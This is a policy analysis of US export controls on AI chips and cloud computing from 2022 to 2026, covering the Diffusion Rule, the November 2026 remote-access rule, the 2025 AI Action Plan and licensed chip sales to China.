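The best defence of this arrangement is that officials knew little about how companies trained frontier models and would have written better rules after a year or two of reports. Existing law also let them license exports but not training at home, so only Congress could have created a domestic licence. Biden said when he signed the 2023 order that Congress still needed to act.

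But the administration did not plan to pair the reports with a licence requirement. When BIS proposed quarterly reporting in September 2024, it justified it mainly on national defence grounds. Biden's national security memorandum on AI followed a few weeks later. As Gibson Dunn notes, it called for the "safety, security, and trustworthiness of American AI innovation writ large", but it assigned the AI Safety Institute to test models with their developers' cooperation and did not propose a power to block releases.

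The Diffusion Rule let validated data centres abroad give customers access to AI models over the internet, and said this would become prohibited only if "equivalent restrictions are put in place for U.S.-based computing resources". This suggests that BIS had considered restrictions at home, but the sentence reads more like a promise of equal treatment for foreign data centres and does not commit anyone to a domestic rule.

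Biden's term ended almost 15 months after his order. BIS took more than ten of those months to propose a rule on quarterly reports and did not finish it in the remaining four. In the administration's last seven weeks, BIS completed both the memory controls and the Diffusion Rule, which takes up 41 pages of the Federal Register. The difference is partly legal, since BIS can put export rules into force before it takes comments, and partly a matter of priorities. If officials saw the reports as groundwork for firmer rules, they had good reason to make the reporting duty permanent before a new president could cancel it.

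So the defence explains why there was no domestic licence by January 2025, but there is little sign that the administration was working towards one.

### How officials justified the chip rules

In October 2022 officials talked mainly about the Chinese state. BIS (2022) said that advanced chips and chipmaking equipment could help China, which already had a nuclear arsenal, modernise its armed forces, develop weapons of mass destruction and abuse human rights. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) described the rules as restrictions on chips "used in military applications". The next year BIS said that China was using AI to try to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. These statements fit the rivalry with China much better than a general concern about dangerous AI.

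By January 2025, the reasons for chip controls were broader than in 2022 and included catastrophic risk as usually understood. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the published text of the Diffusion Rule, begins with an intelligence assessment that AI could serve advanced military and intelligence purposes, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It gives the example of a model that explains how to make a chemical or biological weapon and helps the user fix mistakes. It also cites a warning from the Department of Homeland Security that AI could make such weapons easier to develop for "both state and non-state actors".

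That opening list of dangers did not include loss of control, and the White House did not mention it in its summary of the rule. Biden's domestic order had covered loss of control, but there the administration could only collect information. It justified the chip licences by what hostile people might do with AI.

The catastrophic-risk argument also fits only part of the Diffusion Rule. It supports the security standards, because a terrorist might steal model weights from a badly guarded data centre in a Tier 2 country. Requiring American cloud companies to keep half their computing power in the United States seems much less likely to stop a terrorist. The White House justified that requirement with arguments about economic strength and national power, saying it wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" and did not want the country to "offshore this critical technology".

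### The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced the rule's rescission in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. In January, Gibson Dunn had expected much of the rule to survive under Trump because it would serve his stated aims of protecting America's technological edge and closing loopholes in export controls.

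BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Morrison Foerster notes that industry and several allied governments had protested the rule. These objections are commercial and diplomatic, and the announcement did not address the risk of non-experts building weapons. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the administration would share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries.

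The United States still treated China as an adversary in its chip policy. On the same day, BIS issued guidance about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the possible consequences of letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models, and the tactics smugglers use to divert shipments. The chip and memory controls of 2022 to 2024 remained in force.

BIS had announced the end of the Diffusion Rule without repealing it. The law firm Baker McKenzie warned clients in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* that the text of the regulations had not changed. The licence requirement for model weights therefore remained in the regulations, unenforced, until BIS removed it in November 2026.

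## Identity checks on cloud customers, from the 2024 proposal to the November 2026 rule

The Biden administration's chip rules stopped a company in Shanghai from buying H100s without a licence, but the company could still rent them remotely. It could upload its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia or Oregon, train a model there, and download the result. For a customer that only wants the model, this is nearly as good as owning the chips.

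Chinese companies seem to have rented computing power abroad widely. As controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, according to an article in the National Law Review. Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but new data centres in the region also sold computing power to Chinese customers, apparently legally.

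A company that rents out chips keeps more control over them than one that sells them, because it can cut a customer off at any time. But that only helps if the company knows who the customer is.

### The January 2024 proposal

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal carried out two presidential orders. Trump had signed the first on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term, to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names. Biden's order of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large AI models.

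A provider would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, phone number, means of payment and IP addresses. It would also have had to find out who really owned the account and make sure that its foreign resellers did the same. If it learned that a foreign customer was training a large model that could be used for cyberattacks, it would have had 15 days to tell the department. Biden's order set a default threshold of 10^26 operations for such models, the same figure that applied to American developers.

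Providers would not have had to verify or report American customers in this way, although they would first have had to determine which customers were American. American developers already had their own reporting duty, so the government would have learned about very large training runs by both Americans and foreigners. But the proposal would also have let the department restrict or ban accounts held by particular foreigners or in particular countries, a power it did not have over American developers.

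This is partly because the department was relying on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate transactions involving a foreign interest once he has declared a national emergency. The act gives him no general power over a contract between two American companies.

The department took comments until 29 April 2024. It does not appear to have issued a final rule by December 2026, so cloud providers never had to comply. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training. He did not cancel his own 2021 order, so the department could still finish the part about identity checks.

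### Is renting out a chip an export?

BIS had said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that cloud rentals were outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an alert by the law firm WilmerHale, quotes the agency's reasoning that a company providing computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Similarly, BIS did not count a foreigner's remote use of software on American servers as an export, provided the foreigner could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

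Members of Congress tried to change this with the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would expand the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could restrict foreign adversaries' use of AI chips and other controlled technology through cloud services. The House passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). BIS had argued for the bill, but it was not law as of 18 November 2026. It will lapse when Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts. Another chip bill, the AI Overwatch Act, also has a clause on remote access.

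The Commerce Department took a smaller step earlier in 2026, when it issued guidance that it would enforce the licence requirement for chips going to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips went to their offices elsewhere. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

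### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 15 November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027. As in 2022, BIS used its power to skip the usual notice and comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described this as rushing. BIS's announcement (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. It is odd for an agency to say this about its own regulation, and WilmerHale took it as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

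The main part of the rule, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, attaches the licence requirement to the chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or servers containing them, needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or with an ultimate parent there. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States, and an American company that operates one abroad gets no exemption from this section. BIS reviews applications case by case.

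BIS adds together the chips in "linked data centers", meaning sites networked so that they can share work as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting chips between them. If an operator in Malaysia rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in one building and 400 in another, and links the two, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the chips need a licence. Two unconnected data centres would apparently count separately, but the customer would find it much harder to train one model across them.

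Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the requirement also covers middlemen. BIS says it applies to a customer from an unrestricted country that uses the chips to train models for a D:5 company or to provide models to one. This could cause trouble for, say, a Singaporean start-up with a few Chinese business customers, because the operator of its data centre would need to know whom the start-up sells to.

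A data centre might also buy its chips legally and only later start serving Chinese companies. BIS treats that change of use as a new transfer, so the operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that suppliers whose sales do not need a licence still have to warn the buyer about this.

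### Checking the customer's customers

The EAR's definition of "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by failing to ask. BIS expects the seller to obtain the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including checks on whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

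Private companies therefore do much of the investigating. A server maker that wanted to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Jakarta, for example, would have to ask which companies rent capacity there and who owns them, and keep records that it could show to BIS. BIS had already taken a similar approach to sales to China itself. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, made checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of certain licences.

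Data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale complains that the rule does not define "significant" here or identify which prohibition the licence would lift. By "significant", BIS presumably meant 12 million TPP.

The only exception is for commercial recommender systems. A Chinese-owned shopping site can rent any number of chips in Singapore to choose which products to show customers, provided the chips are used for nothing else and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The exception excludes systems that generate new content, so it would not apply if the same chips were also used to write product descriptions. BIS says recommenders do not pose the same threat to national security, and the exception also saves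 data centres from losing a good deal of business.

### How low the threshold is

BIS did not translate 12 million TPP into numbers of chips, but the calculation is simple. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832.

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre therefore crosses the threshold when it supplies its 758th H100 to covered companies, or its 95th server if each holds eight chips. Fewer chips are needed if they are newer, and the National Law Review article puts the figure at 223 for Nvidia's B300, or four of the large racks in which Nvidia sells them.

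Under the Diffusion Rule, a single customer could have received more than twice the computing power of 95 H100 servers each year without a licence. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, but 95 H100 servers use only about one megawatt.

Dividing 12 million TPP by the bit length gives a speed that can be compared with the 10^20 operations a second at which Biden's order had required owners to report a cluster:

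- at 8-bit precision, 12,000,000 ÷ 8 = 1,500,000 trillion, or 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second, which is about 67 times below the cluster threshold
- at 16-bit precision, 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, which is about 133 times below it

The second result also shows how long 758 H100s would need to reach the old reporting threshold for a training run, if they achieved 40 per cent of their peak speed:

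7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 330 million seconds, or about ten and a half years

Nobody would train a model this way, because the chips would be obsolete long before it was finished. So a Chinese company can need a supplier with a licence for computing power that could not produce a 10^26 model in any useful time. An American company with a cluster a hundred times larger had, at most, to file a report, and it has not had to do so since January 2025.

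A low threshold makes sense partly because developers do useful work with far less than 10^26 operations, and they need chips to run models as well as to train them. BIS says it wanted to cover computing power that could train or run advanced models, including for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and disinformation. The biological threshold in Biden's order was only 10^23 operations, which 758 H100s could reach in about four days. If the worry is a model that helps someone design a pathogen, 12 million TPP may even be too high, though that worry applies just as much to a tenant in Texas, whom nobody has to check.

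Section 744.24 does not apply to chips in an American data centre, because they have not been exported. A Chinese company that loses access to 1,000 H100s in Malaysia could try to rent the same number in the United States. Other restrictions might stop particular customers, but this rule would not. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the American provider to identify the company. The gap is easier to explain by BIS's authority, which is over exports, than by an aim of keeping computing power from China.

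### Five more countries and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS thinks smugglers are especially likely to divert chips through these five countries. It can add other countries, and it has threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system. It issued the rule while American policymakers were looking into whether Megaspeed, a company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, had let some of them reach China. According to Holland & Knight, chips for the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, with an exception for preapproved companies.

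Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence in the five countries. Their suppliers instead send BIS a monthly report. According to a National Law Review (2026) summary of the rule, the report lists the companies involved and their parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. A Malaysian cloud company that orders 5,000 chips for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur must therefore wait for BIS to approve the sale, while an American competitor there can buy the same chips without a licence as long as its supplier reports the sale.

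This difference is partly reasonable. BIS can investigate and punish an American company more easily than a Malaysian one, which might make diversion less likely. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage in some fast-growing markets. An American operator that rents out more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies still needs a licence under section 744.24, so it cannot use the exemption to avoid the main restriction.

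BIS also used the rule to repeal the Diffusion Rule, a year and a half after announcing that it would not enforce it. This removed the country tiers, the worldwide licence requirement, the special status for approved data centres and the control on model weights. BIS still claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, even after another company builds them into a foreign server. The new controls cover fewer countries, but for a Chinese company renting computing power abroad, they are much stricter than what BIS had been enforcing.

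### Did BIS have the authority?

The main legal problem is that BIS appears to be regulating a service, when its power covers only exports and transfers. WilmerHale thinks BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act shows that the agency believed it needed a new law. BIS did not get one, and went ahead with the rule under its existing power.

BIS's best answer is that it is still controlling chips. It has long refused to let exporters ship goods for certain uses, and a seller who knows that a server will be used to train models for a Chinese military contractor is in a similar position to one who knows that a machine tool will be used to make missile parts. This argument seems strong for chips that have not yet been sold. It is weaker for chips that a foreign company already owns and has installed, because BIS then has to argue that a server in Kuala Lumpur has been "transferred" when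 someone new logs in to it.

BIS also claims that some of these rentals were illegal all along. Its October 2023 rule required a licence for chips sent "for an entity" headquartered in China. In the new rule's preamble, BIS says this wording always covered a Chinese company that had remote use of more than half of a data centre's computing power. It tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

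The two tests can give different results. If a Chinese company rents all 600 chips in a small data centre of H100s, it is below the new threshold but, on BIS's reading, breaks the old rule if the exporter knew whom the chips were for. If the company rents 1,000 chips out of 10,000, only the new threshold applies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put that earlier rule into effect on 17 November 2023, so companies could face questions about three years of deals. Lawyers are sceptical. Morrison Foerster call the claims about past deployments "contestable", and the National Law Review article mocks them. It is hard to see why BIS would have asked Congress for power over remote access if it thought its own rule already prohibited the most obvious cases. But a data centre built for a single Chinese tenant does look like a way of buying chips through someone else, and a court might accept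 BIS's reading for those arrangements. Few companies will want to test this in court, because the 2018 Act exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review and a foreign data centre that sues the agency will still need chips from American suppliers afterwards.

### Should providers check every large customer?

Some researchers would base the checks on how much computing power a customer uses rather than on nationality. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the government require cloud companies to identify customers above a high computing threshold, keep records on them and report the risky ones, much as banks do. Officials would adjust the threshold as the technology changed. Egan and Heim wanted the scheme to close the loophole in export controls and give the government information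 about frontier AI development.

Checking domestic customers as well fits the catastrophic-risk rationale much better than checking only foreign ones. It would also make the check on foreign customers work better. A Chinese company that wants to hide its identity can set up a subsidiary in Delaware, and a provider that looks closely only at customers who seem foreign may never learn who owns the subsidiary.

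The cost objection is strong against the 2024 proposal, which covered every foreign customer of an American cloud provider, even those renting a single small server. It is much weaker if the checks start at a high threshold. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $13 million. A provider that signs a contract of that size will already have found out who is paying, and also asking who owns the company should add little cost.

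Privacy is the more serious worry. A government list of who is training what would contain valuable trade secrets, and officials could misuse it or lose it to hackers. Customers may also fear that their provider will read their data to see what they are working on, and some foreign customers would move to a cloud company outside the United States. But a provider can learn the scale of a training run from its billing records, which show how many chips a customer used and for how long. A law could limit the reports to the scale of the run and the customer's identity and owners, keep them confidential, and forbid inspection of customers' data without a court order. With those limits, and a threshold high enough to leave out ordinary businesses and university laboratories, the case for checking everyone above it seems better than the case against.

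The checks would still miss some of the most important developers, because a company that trains models on chips in its own data centre has no cloud provider to identify or report it. The government would need something like the cluster reports of 2023 to cover those companies.

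## The July 2025 AI Action Plan

In Executive Order 14179, signed in January 2025, Trump told his advisers to write an action plan for AI. They published it on 23 July 2025. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is probably the fullest official account of why the administration wanted strict controls on adversaries and little regulation at home. Its first sentence says the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and the arguments for both policies mostly start from that race.

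The plan has no legal force of its own. The law firm McDermott describes its contents as nonbinding policy goals in *White House releases “America’s AI Action Plan”* (2025). No one outside the government had to comply with a recommendation until an agency, the president or Congress acted on it.

### Controls on adversaries and exports to partners

The White House argued that denying adversaries compute was "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". It mostly wanted to enforce the existing chip controls better.

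The plan's most novel idea was location verification. BIS has trouble checking whether an exported chip is still where the buyer said it would be. A chip can provide some evidence of its location by answering a message from a server in a known place, because the delay limits how far away the chip can be. The White House only recommended that officials "explore" such features with industry. Members of both parties in both houses of Congress applauded the recommendation, according to TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that it also boosted the Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking chips.

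The White House also wanted the Commerce Department to work with intelligence officials to find out where smugglers were diverting chips. Officials would then check more buyers in the riskiest countries, especially those where BIS had no export control officer.

The White House wanted new controls on subsystems, the components of the machines that make chips. The United States and its allies had restricted the main machines but left many of the components uncontrolled. A Chinese company that could not buy a whole machine might still buy components to repair an old one or build its own.

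American controls are less effective if companies in allied countries sell China what American companies cannot. The White House wanted allies to copy the controls. If their companies supplied China instead, it proposed using the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to many goods made abroad, and secondary tariffs, which penalise a country for trading with another country.

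The White House wanted to export complete American AI systems, from chips to applications, to any country "willing to join America's AI alliance", because it thought that countries unable to buy American technology would turn to rivals. The argument is partly commercial, but it also fits the rivalry with China, since a country whose hospitals and ministries rely on Chinese AI may find it hard to switch later.

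### Fewer rules at home

The White House's main argument for deregulation was that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It said Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", so it was objecting to the rules that might follow as much as to the reporting duty itself.

The plan recommended that the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hindered AI. The White House budget office would then work with agencies to revise or repeal rules that unnecessarily hindered it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, would review investigations begun under Biden and try to change past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation.

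The White House also wanted to use federal money to discourage restrictive state laws. Agencies with discretionary funds for AI would consider a state's regulations and limit its funding if those regulations might make the money less effective. The plan says that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws that do not unduly restrict innovation, but it does not define "prudent", so a state considering a safety law could not tell in advance whether the law would reduce its funding.

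The White House wanted to exempt more data centre construction from full environmental review, coordinate the remaining permits through a federal programme called FAST-41, and open federal land to developers. It attached the security condition that adversaries' technology be kept out of the infrastructure. But it did not propose that companies get faster permits in return for telling the government what they would train in a data centre.

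### Safety measures that do not fit the contrast

The White House did take some dangers of American AI seriously. It said that the most powerful systems might soon create new risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that the inner workings of frontier systems were "poorly understood".

The plan directed CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to lead evaluations of frontier models for these risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". Testing would therefore stay voluntary. The White House wanted it in large part because of foreign rivals. American models were the most advanced, so the White House expected their risks to be "a preview" of what adversaries would soon have. Biden's order had also covered models that evade human control, a risk the plan did not list for CAISI to evaluate.

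The plan's proposal on nucleic acid orders was much firmer. Laboratories buy custom DNA and RNA from specialist companies, and a malicious customer could order parts of a dangerous virus. Careful suppliers screen each sequence against known threats and verify the customer's identity. The White House wanted to require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that do both, and to enforce the requirement instead of relying on suppliers' own assurances.

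This would have been compulsory for laboratories with federal funding, but not for AI developers. A private company without federal research money could still have used a careless supplier. Even so, the proposal fits the catastrophic-risk rationale well, because screening could stop an attack no matter which country's model had helped the attacker.

The plan also includes a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military's research funder. It would study interpretability (working out why a model produces a particular output), ways to control AI systems, and resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail. The White House's main justification was that the armed forces cannot easily rely on unpredictable systems when lives are at stake. Developers would benefit from the results but would not have to use them.

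### Chinese and American models

The White House wanted CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. It also wanted CAISI to look for backdoors and other malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems that Americans were using.

American developers faced a political test only if they wanted federal contracts. The White House recommended that the government buy large language models only from developers who made them "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

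Some of this difference is sensible, since a Chinese developer that had planted a backdoor would be unlikely to disclose it to CAISI. But an American model could also have hidden flaws, and the White House let American developers decide whether to cooperate.

CAISI can also test many Chinese models without permission because their developers publish the weights. By late August 2026 it had published evaluations of three: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 evaluation, conducted jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, covered the model's cyber abilities. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, found no public record of how agencies had used the results.

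The White House also encouraged American companies to publish weights, though it left the decision to them. It hoped that American open models would become standards for business and research around the world. Publishing weights is in tension with the chip controls, because a Chinese company that cannot get enough chips to train a leading model could download an American one. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House said it wanted to stop adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment".

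### The American AI exports programme

On the day he released the plan, Trump also signed Executive Order 14320, which created the American AI Exports Program. The program started in October 2025, according to *Commerce Dept Solicits Proposals for AI Exports Program* (Edwards, 2026), and the Commerce Department accepted proposals for standing packages from 1 April to 30 June 2026.

Companies apply in groups, or consortia. A "pre-set" consortium must offer five layers: hardware (such as chips and servers), data pipelines and labelling, models, security, and applications for uses such as healthcare or education. An "on-demand" consortium forms around one deal and supplies only the layers the buyer needs (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026).

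Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* sets out the conditions for pre-set groups. Commerce presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51 per cent of its hardware, by value, comes from the United States. Foreign companies can join unless they are in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, or someone there owns or controls them. Each group must name a target market and the foreign competition there. A group's case is stronger if American help could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology.

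A successful group gets introductions to foreign governments, referrals for federal financing, and priority when BIS reviews its export licences. These benefits could be valuable, but the programme adds no safety requirements for what its members develop and sell at home.

The department received 78 applications and named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, using the administration's new term "super intelligence". *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that applications for on-demand deals would open on 30 November.

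Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, had warned in June that the programme could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. They wanted the administration to use it as a tool of economic statecraft. Salesforce, one of the companies chosen, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so it is not obvious how much help it needed. The preference for contested markets partly addresses this criticism, if officials apply it strictly.

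The administration also makes deals directly with governments. On 23 November it agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American companies' data centres there. The deal sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance.

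QAI's share matches, in number of chips, the Diffusion Rule's doubled cap of about 100,000 H100s for a country with a security agreement, but newer chips are much faster. If QAI bought only Nvidia B300s, which have about 3.4 times the TPP of an H100, it would receive the equivalent of roughly 340,000 H100s. Commerce's announcement emphasizes trade, including "tens of billions of dollars" of chip exports and the American surplus with Qatar.

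### What agencies had done by December 2026

Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The Wilson Center checked all 103 recommendations on 27 August 2026, about a month after that period ended. It judged that agencies had completed a public administrative output for seven, partly implemented 54 and were still working on nine. It could not verify progress on the other 33 from public records, although some of that work may have been secret.

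Agencies had made uneven progress on the controls abroad:

- **Location verification.** No federal rule appears to require it. BIS instead relied on customer checks and reports in its November 2026 rule.
- **Diversion.** BIS also used that rule to tackle smuggling through five countries. Later in November the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List with a presumption of denial, as reported in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, so the plan can take only part of the credit.
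- **Chipmaking subsystems.** By late August the administration had made no major changes to Biden's controls on chipmaking equipment, and the November rule dealt with chips and servers.
- **Allies.** In June 2026, 35 countries signed a statement on AI at a summit of Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains. The summit covered security, minerals and common standards, but there is little sign that the countries agreed to copy American export controls. In August the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

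Malaysia, one of the five countries in the November rule, had begun to tighten its oversight. Its trade minister said that month that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

At home, the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on burdensome regulations in September 2025. In December, Trump's Executive Order 14365 tied federal grants to a review of state AI laws.

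Another order, signed the day the plan was released, told agencies to speed up permits for data centres. The first data centre project in the FAST-41 programme was an expansion in Richmond by the company QTS, and a campus in Ohio followed. The Department of Energy chose four federal sites for development, although it had begun looking before the plan came out. The Wilson Center found no evidence yet that the changes had shortened permitting times or produced a finished data centre.

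The biosecurity proposal had made little visible progress by late August. Laboratories with federal life-sciences funding still followed a 2024 framework that relied on suppliers to attest that they screened orders. The audit found neither the enforcement the White House had wanted nor a system for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. The plan's one firm safety requirement had therefore not yet been put into effect, while agencies had at least started using the new permit route.

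### Do the two halves fit together?

The Wilson Center thinks the plan's deregulation and export promotion work together. It praises the plan for covering the whole AI ecosystem, including energy, data centres and applications as well as models. On this view, the country with the largest ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits for decades. Deregulation helps American companies build that ecosystem, and exports spread it abroad. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Goes All in on Export Controls and Enforcement* similarly treats export promotion and stricter enforcement as complementary. A company can sell widely to partners and still have to make sure its customers do not pass the chips to an adversary.

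BusinessGhana's *Trump’s AI Action Plan aims to block chip exports to China* is more critical, noting that the plan lacked details on how to enforce the chip restrictions and that the administration had already contradicted itself several times. In July 2025, the month the plan was released, officials let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of chips designed for China, only months after restricting them. This criticism applies only to export policy, and it looks stronger in hindsight. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that BIS approved licences for that many chips between December 2025 and May 2026, although the records do not confirm any deliveries.

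The plan's text seems mostly coherent as a strategy for beating China, apart from its support for open weights. The sales to China are a problem with how the administration acted on the plan. The plan is much weaker as a strategy for preventing catastrophe. The White House accepted that frontier models might help people build biological weapons and that developers often could not explain what their models did, but it proposed no safety duty for those developers.

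## Licensed chip sales to China in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's sales decisions are the clearest evidence that export controls did not simply tighten after 2022. In April 2025 it blocked sales of a chip Nvidia had designed for China. By January 2026 it was willing to license a chip more than six times as powerful. BIS approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but only a small share seems to have arrived, partly because the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying them.

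### The H20 and the 15 per cent share

In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay just below the 2023 limits. American and Chinese negotiators met in Geneva and London over the following weeks, and Trump's team insisted that the H20 was not negotiable. On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to approve its licences. AMD received the same assurance for its MI308 chip.

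Hawkins (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent acknowledged the H20 restrictions were "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". The United States wanted China to sell more of the rare-earth minerals used in many high-tech products.

In August Trump added the condition that Nvidia pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD accepted a similar arrangement. The White House press secretary said that the Commerce Department was still working out "the legality of it, the mechanics of it", according to Tom's Hardware. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the licences did not mention the payment, so it is unclear what BIS could have done if a company had shipped the chips but withheld the payment.

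Trump called the H20 "obsolete", but Chinese authorities took it seriously enough to ask Nvidia whether someone could track the chips or switch them off remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. Chinese regulators later banned H20 imports.

### The H200 and the conditions of January 2026

In November 2025 Trump decided against selling China a reduced version of Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its best chip from the previous generation, and that the government would take 25 per cent. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes him as saying the policy would "support American jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American taxpayers".

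BIS put the policy into its regulations on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000, move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from memory, and were already on sale in the United States. To get this review, an exporter has to certify several things:

- **Supply.** The sale will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. This resembles the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have given American buyers priority.
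- **Volume.** China and Macau will receive no more than half as much computing power from the product as American customers have received since its launch.
- **Users.** No military user or weapons programme will get the chips or have remote access to them. The exporter must also list any remote customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- **Model weights.** If the buyer rents out the chips, it will not transfer weights trained on them to anyone whom the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
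- **Testing.** An independent American laboratory will check a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application says.

The condition on weights is hard to reconcile with the Chinese practice of publishing them. Read literally, it might stop a company from releasing an open model it trained on rented H200s.

BIS did not ask whether Chinese buyers would test their models for dangerous abilities. The ban on weapons programmes serves the goal of reducing catastrophic risk, but it would not stop a careless commercial developer from building a dangerous model.

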